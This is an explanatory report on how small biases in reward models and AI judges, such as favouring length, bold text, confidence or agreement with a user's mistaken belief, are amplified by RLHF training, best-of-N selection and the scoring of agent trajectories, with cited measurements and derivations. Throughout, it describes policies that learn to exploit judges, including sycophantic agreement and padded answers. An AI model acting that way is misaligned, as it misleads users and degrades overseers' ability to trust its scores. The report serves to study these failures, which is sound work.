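# How small biases in reward models grow under optimisation and in AI agents

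## What a reward model is and what counts as distortion

A reward model gives a numerical score to the output of another AI system. Developers use the scores to train that system or to choose among several of its outputs. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they will pick, and a language model then trains to produce outputs that score well. The score stands in for a quality, such as the helpfulness of an answer, that nobody can measure directly on millions of outputs. Researchers call that quality the true reward. Every reward model's scores differ from the true reward on some outputs, and if these errors favour an irrelevant feature, even slightly, training pushes the system towards that feature.

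In this report, the policy is the system whose outputs are scored. A judge is any automatic scorer of those outputs, whether a trained reward model or a language model instructed to evaluate them.

### A summariser that drifted towards length

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They paid people to read a post and pick the better of two summaries, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. They trained reward models on these comparisons, the larger of which had 6.7 billion parameters.

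To find out what the reward models had learned, they asked people to improve summaries with minimal edits, and counted how often each reward model gave the edited version the higher score. The larger model did so for 82.8% of the edits, close to the 84.1% that a separate group of human evaluators preferred. This overall figure hardly reflects the model's bias towards longer summaries. When the edits made a summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

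The policies trained on these scores wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time, about five points less than before the correction. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over a model of the same size that had only imitated human summaries. Some of the extra length was probably useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post, and the experiment does not separate useful length from length due to the reward model's bias toward longer summaries. The task also called for summaries of under 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left little room for them to get longer.

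### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons are choices, and a reward model outputs numbers. The usual bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

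To fit the reward model, a developer takes a language model, adds a final layer that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. A pair contributes 0.31 to that average if the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, so wrongly ordered pairs have the most influence on the weights.

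The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 points to every output's score changes no probability, so Stiennon and colleagues could shift their scores to make the reference summaries average zero. The formula also does not take into account why a person chose an answer. Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. The scores that fit this best put the longer answer 0.2 points ahead, and the fitting procedure treats that gap exactly as it would treat a real difference in quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that longer responses are systematically over-represented among the chosen responses in preference data.

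A developer can also skip the fitting and prompt a general-purpose language model to judge outputs. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common setup in which the prompt contains the user's query, the policy's output and one criterion from a rubric, and the language model answers true or false. The output receives the weight attached to that criterion if the answer is true, and zero otherwise. Reinforcement learning can then use this number like a fitted score. The developer doesn't have to collect comparisons for this purpose, but the scores reflect any biases the language model already has.

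Judges can also be pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise judge scores each output alone, as a Bradley-Terry reward model does after training on pairs. A pairwise judge compares two outputs and picks the better one. Prompted language models can do either.

### Two uses of a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces outputs, the judge scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If nothing held it back, the policy could drift a long way from ordinary text. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before optimisation. The objective is to find the policy π that maximises

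E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y is an output that π produces for it, and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over the outputs of π, of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they part. The weight β sets the price: an output that training has made ten times as likely loses 0.12 points when β is 0.05, and 0.81 points when β is 0.35. The best policy under this objective is the reference policy reweighted towards high-scoring outputs.

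Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to the outputs on which the reward model trained. The strength of optimisation is 1/β, and modest changes to it can have large effects. Against one of their reward models they trained three policies, with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and the KL divergence from the reference policy came to 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0. Halving β multiplied the departure by five. (Readers who turn to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, will find the same objective with β inverted, so that a large β there means strong optimisation.)

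Best-of-N selection needs no training. The policy draws N outputs for a prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger N means stronger optimisation. The departure from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. By this measure, picking the best of 512 summaries moves the outputs less than the training run with β at 0.07 did.

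### Noise and systematic bias

Random errors in a judge's ratings tend to cancel out when many ratings are averaged, but a consistent bias remains. Suppose a short answer has a true reward of 1.0 and a long answer has a true reward of 0.9. Raters score each answer many times, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, ten times the gap in quality. A second group of raters has the same random error and a slight bias towards length, which adds 0.2 points to the long answer. The table gives the chance that the short answer, which is better, gets the higher average.

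| Ratings per answer | Random error only | Random error plus 0.2 for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 47% |
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

With a single rating, the two groups are almost impossible to tell apart, and the random error looks like much the bigger problem. The random error averages out with more data, but for the group that favours length, more data only makes the wrong answer more certain. The random error is noise, while the preference for length is a systematic bias, an error that goes in the same direction whenever some feature is present.

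Pooling helps with real labels. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common verdict of three labelers instead of a single verdict, agreement with the researchers' own judgements rose from 72% to 77%. But a bias that labelers and researchers share would not lower either number, so this kind of agreement is weak evidence that the labels are unbiased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that averaging removes the effects of stress on raters if those effects are independent and centred on the raters' normal judgement. If stress persistently shifts judgements in one direction, the shift survives averaging, even when each rater works independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not yet measured how large such a shift is.

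A reward model usually gives the same output the same score every time, so its noise consists of errors that follow no recognisable feature of the output, with some scores too high and others too low. Over many prompts these errors mostly cancel, so the policy learns no consistent habit from them, whereas a bonus for length favours longer outputs on every prompt.

### Distortion belongs to a judge and the outputs it meets

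It is tempting to treat the error of a judge as a fixed property, like the error of a bathroom scale. But a bias that depends on a feature costs nothing where the feature is absent. Distortion is therefore the gap between a judge's scores and true reward on the outputs that a particular policy produces:

distortion(r, π) = E[r(x, y) − r*(x, y)], with y drawn from π

where r* is the true reward on the same scale as r. Because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, the informative quantity is how much this gap changes from one policy to another.

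Suppose a judge adds 0.2 points to every long answer and is otherwise perfect. If the reference policy writes long answers 10% of the time, its scores are too high by 0.02 on average. If training raises that share to 95%, the average error grows more than ninefold, to 0.19, even though the judge hasn't changed. A test set might not reveal this bias. When both answers in a test pair are long, or both short, the bonus cancels, and when they differ in length, it changes the verdict only if the longer answer is worse by less than 0.2. The audit distribution is the fixed set of outputs used to test a judge, and the policy-induced distribution is the outputs of the optimised policy. Accuracy on one does not guarantee accuracy on the other.

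Stiennon and colleagues observed this with human raters. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a weaker KL penalty than the last. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labelers liked the summaries less, though the reward model predicted otherwise, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Optimising a score past the point where true reward starts to fall is called overoptimisation. They also tested ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE agreed with labelers on about 57% of pairs from models that had only imitated human summaries, but on only about 50%, the same as chance, for pairs from the policies trained on human feedback.

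The results are more mixed for a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. It has high accuracy on standard benchmarks, which are collections of answers with known verdicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 96.4% on RewardBench and 84.1% on the harder RewardBench 2. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used it to train two small chat models from the Qwen3 family. The larger model's answers on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on average, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The smaller model's Arena-Hard-Auto score also rose, from 66.6 to 85.8, but its score on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, fell from 40.1 to 33.9 as its answers there grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

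Li and colleagues attribute the doubling in length to the reward model's bias towards longer answers. As evidence, they repeated the training with the same reward model but scaled each score down according to the answer's length. The larger policy then reached 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the gain had not required the extra length. This does not show that the reward model favours length itself, because it may favour extra detail, which makes answers longer. Both benchmarks also use language models as judges, so neither measures true reward.

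On other outputs the same reward model errs in the opposite direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model write concise correct answers, incorrect answers and wordy versions of the correct answers to school mathematics questions. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or wordy. Fein and colleagues count the Skywork model among several recent reward models that overcorrect and so penalise correct answers for being wordy. How biased this model is about length therefore depends on which outputs it scores.

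### When the output is a whole task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with the help of tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter. What the judge scores is then a trajectory, the full record of the work. Xu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning*, write it as

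τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T)

where each action a is something the policy generates, such as reasoning, a tool call or the final answer, and each observation o is what the tool returns. In the set of test trajectories that Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, assembled for judges of agents, the records run from 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. A trajectory offers a bias far more to attach to than a single answer does, including the number of tool calls and the agent's account of its own work. A judge that reads only the last message can also give a high score to a fluent answer that contradicts what the tool returned.

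An outcome reward model scores only the end result, which takes less work than scoring every step. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) lists training on such scores and imitating successful trajectories as the most common ways to train agents. But *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that a trajectory full of errors earns full reward if it happens to end in the right answer.

A process reward model scores each step, but the meaning of the score varies between designs. In the textbook version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the score estimates the probability that the work so far will lead to a correct final answer. Xu and colleagues instead run fixed checks on particular items, such as whether a quoted passage appears in the source or whether an equation holds, and do not predict success. They state that passing a check establishes only the property it tests,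 so an agent could pass every check and still be wrong.

Many systems combine the two kinds of reward. The formula of Xu and colleagues for the reward at step t is

r_t = w · E · [t = T] + (1 − w) · p_t

where E is the outcome reward, which counts only at the last step T, p_t is the process reward for step t, and w, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between them. With w at 0.5, a trajectory that ends correctly and collects 0.6 in process reward earns 0.8 in total. One that collects the same process reward and ends in a wrong answer still earns 0.3, and if the wrong answers in a batch differ in their process rewards, training will favour some of them over others.

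A developer can also use scores for single steps to guide an agent while it works, by having it propose several next actions and keep the one that the judge scores highest. The tool then runs that action, and the result is added to the history from which the agent chooses its next action. A judge slightly biased towards one more search would therefore influence the history that it scores at the next step.

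## Where small biases in reward models come from and how large they are

Most biases of a reward model come from the comparisons it was trained on. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises an analysis by Moya and colleagues that traces a model's reliance on an irrelevant feature to two properties of the comparisons: how strongly they favour the feature on average, and how closely the feature correlates with real quality. Moya and colleagues studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but both properties matter just as much when a developer fits a reward model first. Comparisons can favour a feature because of raters' own preferences or working conditions, while the correlation with quality arises because good answers tend to share certain surface features.

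### Raters who prefer agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined 15,000 human comparisons of answers from an AI assistant. A language model labelled the answers for 24 features, including agreement with views the user had stated and agreement with views the user had only implied. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. The two kinds of agreement could not be fully separated in the data, so the estimated size of each effect may be unreliable.

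A preference in the labels does not automatically become a reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues worked out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. A comparison between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, cannot put one group ahead of the other. Only a mixed pair can, with one answer from each group. Their mixed-pair bias statistic is

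B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and the average runs over answers that the reference policy would write. The logarithm turns each probability back into the score gap that the Bradley-Terry formula needs to produce it. If raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in every mixed pair, B is 0.2.

Suppose first that some set of scores reproduces the raters' choices exactly through the Bradley-Terry formula. The fitted reward model then scores agreement above correction, on average, if and only if B is greater than zero. B can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. For example, raters might pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. They would then pick agreement in 54% of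 comparisons overall, but B would be −0.09 and the reward model would favour correction, because the few strong rejections outweigh the many mild preferences.

Real preferences rarely fit the formula exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the reward model still favours agreement if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.1 and the average error is 2 percentage points, the threshold is 0.22, which corresponds to raters picking agreement about 55.5% of the time. Below that threshold, the reward model may or may not favour agreement. The proofs also assume unlimited data and a reward model that can represent any scores.

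It is less clear why raters would lean this way. They may find an agreeing answer more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same misconception. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be strongest where the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it.

One study measured how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. The study added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so the reward models favoured correction on most of them. The language model was told which side to take, so its answers may differ from those a policy would write without such instructions.

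### Raters who work under the same conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a simple model of how far stress among raters could shift the pooled labels. If a fraction f of the labels comes from stressed raters, and stress raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by d, the pooled preference for that kind of answer rises by f × d. If f is 20% and d is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted score gap shifts by 0.12.

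Correlation between raters makes the sample less informative but does not change the 3-point shift. In one example, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. A developer would therefore have more trouble measuring the shift.

These values are illustrative. There is little direct evidence on whether people who compare answers for RLHF suffer psychological strain, but researchers and journalists have documented it among content moderators, who often work for the same kinds of contractors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that strained raters would favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The trained models should then show this style mainly on prompts about distress or loss. An audit that found stable labels over time, after accounting for changes in topics,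 models and rating guidelines, would count against the hypothesis.

### Features that accompany good answers

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) counted formatting patterns in the preferred and rejected answers of four preference datasets. In about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of preferred answers and 32% of rejected ones. The gap was wider for bold text in comparisons that GPT-4 judged for the benchmark AlpacaEval, where 43% of preferred answers contained it, against 17% of rejected ones. The AlpacaEval answers came from 258 models, and the better models may use more bold text, so these counts do not show that GPT-4 prefers bold text for its own sake.

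Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by building 200 pairs of answers for each pattern, identical except that one answer had the pattern removed. An unbiased judge would favour the formatted version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured it in 89.5% of the pairs for bold text and about 76% for lists. FsfairX-Llama-3-8B, a Bradley-Terry reward model, favoured bold text in 95.5% and lists in 68.5%, but emojis in only 15%. ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, which scores several aspects of content separately, favoured lists about half the time but bold text in 98% of pairs.

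A judge that favours a pattern in 98% of comparisons may have only a tiny bias towards it. When two answers differ only in bold text, a bonus of 0.01 points for bold decides the comparison as surely as a bonus of 5. The test measures how consistently the judge favours a pattern, not the size of the bonus.

The same tests show that a little biased data is enough to create such a preference. Zhang and colleagues took comparisons scored by GPT-4, removed those containing the pattern, and then added a few pairs in which a formatted answer beat the same answer without the formatting. They trained a reward model on each mixture.

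| Biased pairs added | Favours bold text | Favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

For lists, most of the effect came from the first 0.14%, at most about 100 comparisons. In each of those, the list was the only difference that could explain which response was preferred, and the rest of the data contained no lists that could have counteracted the bias. Ordinary preference data has many lists among both preferred and rejected responses, so the same share of biased labels would probably have a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues also treat the 57.5% for bold text as a bias that survived the filtering, but the evidence is weak because an unbiased model tested on 200 pairs could score up to 7 points from 50% by chance.

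Length is also linked to how people rate responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people say they value in AI responses with what they rate highly. Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. The associations were modest, however. Within a conversation, the model that wrote a response and the response's position together accounted for 19.5% of the variation in ratings, and adding every measured feature of the text raised this to 25.6%. Weights estimated on the first turn predicted people's choices in later turns 54.8% of the time.

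A judge that scores answers against a rubric can favour longer ones even if no rater prefers length and each criterion is sensible. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in which 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that reward leaving something out.

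### Why comparisons leave the reason open

A rater choosing between two answers may weigh accuracy, coherence, tone and length, and may weigh them differently on the next prompt. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) similarly describes a preference as a set of qualities whose weights depend on the prompt and the two answers. The label records only which answer the rater chose, not how the rater weighed these qualities.

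Suppose that in every training comparison the better answer is also the longer one, by 100 words for each point of quality. A reward model that scores only quality fits the data as well as any model can, but so does one that scores only length, at a point per 100 words, and so does any weighted average of the two. They all assign the same probability to every recorded choice, so a developer can't find out which one training has produced by collecting more data of the same kind. In statistical terms, the weight on length is unidentified. The models differ only on answers whose length doesn't match their quality, such as padded ones. A test set with the same correlation won't reveal the difference either, and an automatic search in *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting predict the verdicts in parts of the benchmark RewardBench 2.

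Real data contains good short answers and bad long ones. These would be enough to separate the effect of length from that of quality if the reward model could measure quality accurately. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model that can't. The simulated raters care only about content, but longer answers tend to have better content because a hidden third factor affects both. The reward model receives the exact length of each answer but only a noisy measure of its content. Length therefore helps predict content, and the fitted model gives it some weight.

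Suppose content and length have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, and content is measured with noise that has half the variance of content. If raters give content a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0, the best linear fit gives measured content a weight of 1.2 and length a weight of 0.4. Length gets a third of the weight of content, even though no rater cared about it. Collecting more data wouldn't reduce this bias, but measuring content more accurately would.

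*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports a similar limit on simulated robot tasks. Standard methods improved only marginally as the number of comparisons without stated reasons rose from 200 to 2,000. The paper attributes this to the extra comparisons reinforcing the methods' reliance on irrelevant features. A method that also learned from stated reasons made better use of the additional data. Some datasets for language models include such reasons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters justified each choice in a sentence or two, averaging 215 characters. Raters can use that space to explain that an answer is more accurate, but a rater swayed by an answer's length might not notice its influence and so would not mention it.

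### Sizes measured in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for several biases. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and two built on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI, is also built on Llama 3.1. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, is built on DeBERTa, an older language model, and is much weaker than the others. The table gives one result for each bias, in percentage points unless it shows a percentage or a correlation.

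| Reward model | Length: change in accuracy when the correct answer is wordy | Overconfidence: loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Sycophancy: picks the user's wrong answer | Answer order: spread of accuracy across positions, school mathematics | Style: average correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | 27.1 | 30.8% | 7.6 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | 23.1 | 23.7% | 7.8 | 0.09 |
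| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | 30.6 | 43.1% | 17.2 | 0.12 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | 22.6 | 58.3% | 10.8 | 0.08 |
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | 9.4 | 63.3% | 27.7 | 0.10 |

The length column comes from the school mathematics test described earlier. DeBERTa picks the correct answer 49.5% of the time when that answer is concise, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it is wordy. The four newer models overcorrect and do worse when the correct answer is wordy. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy falls the most, from 81.2% to 56.2%. It is reasonable to score a padded answer below a concise one, but harder to defend a penalty that puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one. On RewardBench 2, the same models' scores rise with length, with a correlation of 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B, possibly because the longer answers there are often better.

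Fein and colleagues tested for overconfidence by putting a phrase of doubt in front of answers to multiple-choice questions, leaving the answers unchanged. When the phrase was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. It fell least for DeBERTa, whose accuracy was already low. The bias was stronger when the phrase was added to wrong answers, where doubt is appropriate. Across five models and four datasets, the reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge in 19 of the 20 combinations. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version 0.7% of the time. In a related test, Fein and colleagues labelled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well the label a model scored highest correlated with whether the answer was correct. The correlation was 0.35 at best and close to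 zero for DeBERTa.

Fein and colleagues tested sycophancy using only questions that the reward model got right when no user expressed a view. They then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models scored the user's answer highest between 24% and 63% of the time. A correct suggestion should never have moved a model away from the correct answer. AllenAI-Llama-8B stayed with it in 99.6% of cases, but DeBERTa did so in only 60%, so some of DeBERTa's switches to wrong answers may come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt. That explanation doesn't work for AllenAI-Llama-8B, so its preference for the user's wrong answer in 58.3% of cases looks like real deference to the user.

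Answer order here means the order of the options within a question, not the order in which a pairwise judge sees two outputs. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option through positions A to D and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across those positions. This standard deviation depends heavily on the subject. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it is 7.6 points on school mathematics and 0.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the options were written out as a sentence, DeBERTa favoured the last one and the other four models favoured the first over the last.

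Bias towards particular styles has to be measured more indirectly. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues computed how probable each answer was under one language model, compared with the median of nine others. They then correlated this relative probability with each reward model's scores, and repeated the calculation for each of the ten language models. The correlations average about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the ranking of answers, but some are larger. All five reward models tend to give higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Because the study compared ordinary answers rather than changing style alone, the correlations could also reflect differences in quality. For example, Skywork-Llama-8B scores text typical of Llama 3.1 higher and text typical of Llama 2 lower, which could be due to a bias towards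 certain styles or to better answers from the newer model.

### Which biases lie along a single direction

Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents that answer as a long list of numbers called activations. If wordy answers differ from concise ones by roughly the same change to those numbers each time, length corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and removing that direction can weaken the bias. To look for such directions, Fein and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell two kinds of example apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. In the results, given as ranges across the five reward models, 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

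| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Answer order | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

Fein and colleagues conclude that length, hedging and answer order are each close to a single direction, and that sycophancy and style are not. Length and hedging fit this description well. The smallest Skywork model is a partial exception for length, because a second classifier could still separate wordy from concise answers, with a result of 0.77. Answer order and style are less distinct than this grouping suggests. In two of the models, the first classifier did no better on order than it typically did on style. Removing one direction also took away most of what the classifier had found for style.

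For sycophancy, the classifier had to distinguish agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with a user who is right, and in four of the five models it did little better than guessing. The two kinds of agreement produce similar activations, so a correction that suppresses the harmful kind is likely to suppress the useful kind too.

Fein and colleagues did not examine how far policies pick up these biases during RLHF, and most of their tests use questions with checkable answers. The effect on a trained policy is also hard to predict from their accuracy figures, which measure how often a bias reverses a verdict. Training responds instead to the number of points a feature adds, and the same number of points can matter more in one model than in another. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Qwen-8B scores preferred answers 10.7 points above rejected ones on average, and AllenAI-Llama-8B only 2.8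 points. A one-point bonus for a confident tone would be less than a tenth of the average gap in the first model and more than a third in the second. Its effect on a policy would also depend on the KL penalty and on how often the reference policy sounds confident to begin with. That frequency changes if developers build new comparisons from the policy's own outputs.

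## How optimisation makes a small bias a common behaviour

How common a feature becomes after training depends on the bonus the judge gives it, the strength of the optimisation, and how often the reference policy produced it. For training with a KL penalty, a short formula links these quantities. It implies that a bonus too small to notice in a single comparison can make an occasional feature common.

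### The reference policy, reweighted by score

The training objective is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy with standard calculus. Take a single prompt and suppose that the probability π(y) of each output y can have any value, as long as the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to maximise is

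Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise this total. Its derivative with respect to π(y), which is r(y) − β · (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1), must therefore have the same value for every output. Solving for π(y) gives the optimum:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's outputs, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a weight that grows exponentially with the score. With β at 0.05, an output that scores 0.1 points more than another gets 7.4 times the weight.

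### What a fixed bonus does

Suppose that a feature, such as a compliment to the user, adds δ points to the score, and that outputs with and without it otherwise score alike. Every output with the feature then gets an extra factor of exp(δ/β), so

odds after training = odds before training × exp(δ/β)

The odds are the share of outputs with the feature divided by the share without it. If 5% of outputs have the feature, the odds are 1 to 19. A δ/β of 4 multiplies the odds by about 55, to 2.9 to 1, which raises the share to 74%.

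| Share before training | δ/β = 2 | δ/β = 4 | δ/β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% |
| 5% | 28% | 74% | 96% |
| 20% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

These ratios are well within reach. Raters who pick the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time produce a bonus of 0.2 points for length. With β at 0.05, a value that Stiennon and colleagues used, δ/β is 4. A preference of 55 to 45 in the comparisons could therefore take long answers from 5% of the output to 74%. With β at 0.10 the share would reach 28%. (Reward models use different scales, so the same β can mean strong optimisation with one and weak optimisation with another.)

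The formula applies to real quality in the same way. An answer that is better by 0.2 points gets the same factor of 55, and if the longer answer is worse by 0.1 points, its advantage falls to 0.1 points. An irrelevant feature therefore spreads most easily where it does not affect quality, because no loss of quality then offsets the bias.

The growth follows an S-shaped curve. A share that starts at 5% reaches 10% when δ/β is 0.7, 50% when it is 2.9 and 95% when it is 5.9. When δ/β is 0.1, the share rises only to 5.5%, so a trial run with weak optimisation can make a bias look harmless.

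The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy can adopt one habit while staying close to the reference policy. If the reference policy shows a feature 5% of the time, a policy that always shows it and is otherwise unchanged has a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0. All three policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained with different penalties moved further than that. Any of them could have adopted such a habit completely, and researchers could not have detected it from the KL divergence alone.

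Real training only approximates the optimum. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward creates the pressure towards a single kind of outcome, and that the KL penalty opposes this pressure. Without a penalty, the best policy would always produce the highest-scoring output, however small its lead, so the size of the bonus would not matter.

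*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β can also make real policies less varied than the optimum. It considers rewards of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for all others. A language model can easily learn to produce one valid output, by making each of its tokens likely in turn, but may be unable to reproduce the full variety of valid outputs. As β falls, the reward gained from validity outweighs the variety lost, so training tends towards policies that produce fewer distinct outputs. The paper calls this a qualitative prediction. If it is right, a feature with no bonus could also become common because the few remaining outputs happen to have it.

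### When the bonus is not fixed

Most features do not add the same number of points every time. Answers that agree with the user may also be shorter or more confident than answers that correct the user, and their scores may vary more. Shapira and colleagues prove a general result that covers such cases. Let g(y) be 1 if an output has the feature and 0 if it does not. In the notation used here, the change that training produces is

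E_π*[g] − E_ref[g] = Cov_ref(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance on the right is positive if, among the reference policy's own outputs, those with the feature have a higher average value of exp(r/β). Training then makes the feature more common. If the covariance is negative, training makes it rarer. For a yes-or-no feature with an initial share of p, the same result reads

change in share = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

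where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over outputs with the feature, and m₀ is the average over outputs without it. With a fixed bonus, m₁ is exp(δ/β) times m₀, which leads back to the odds formula.

Under weak optimisation, exp(r/β) is almost linear in r, so the change in the feature's share is roughly p · (1 − p)/β times the gap between the average scores of outputs with and without the feature. This gap, which can come from raters' leanings, therefore determines whether training at first makes the feature more or less common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect any bias from stressed raters to grow in the same way. Over a whole set of prompts, the direction depends on the average covariance between the feature and the reward, so agreement can increase overall even if it falls on some prompts.

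The covariance depends on both the judge and the reference policy. Optimising against the same judge can make a feature more common in one policy and rarer in another, if the feature tends to appear in high-scoring answers from the first and low-scoring answers from the second.

### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, with ranks in place of scores. Let U(y) be the probability that a fresh output from the reference policy scores no higher than y. An output wins if the other N − 1 draws all score below it, which happens with probability U(y) to the power N − 1, and any of the N draws can be the winner. From this Shapira and colleagues derive

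E_best-of-N[g] − E_ref[g] = N · Cov_ref(g, U^(N−1))

This formula describes the selection procedure exactly, as long as no two outputs tie for the highest score, whereas the formula for KL-penalised training describes an ideal optimum. A feature becomes more common if it tends to appear in very highly ranked outputs, and a larger N puts more weight on the very highest ranks. Only the ranking matters, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result.

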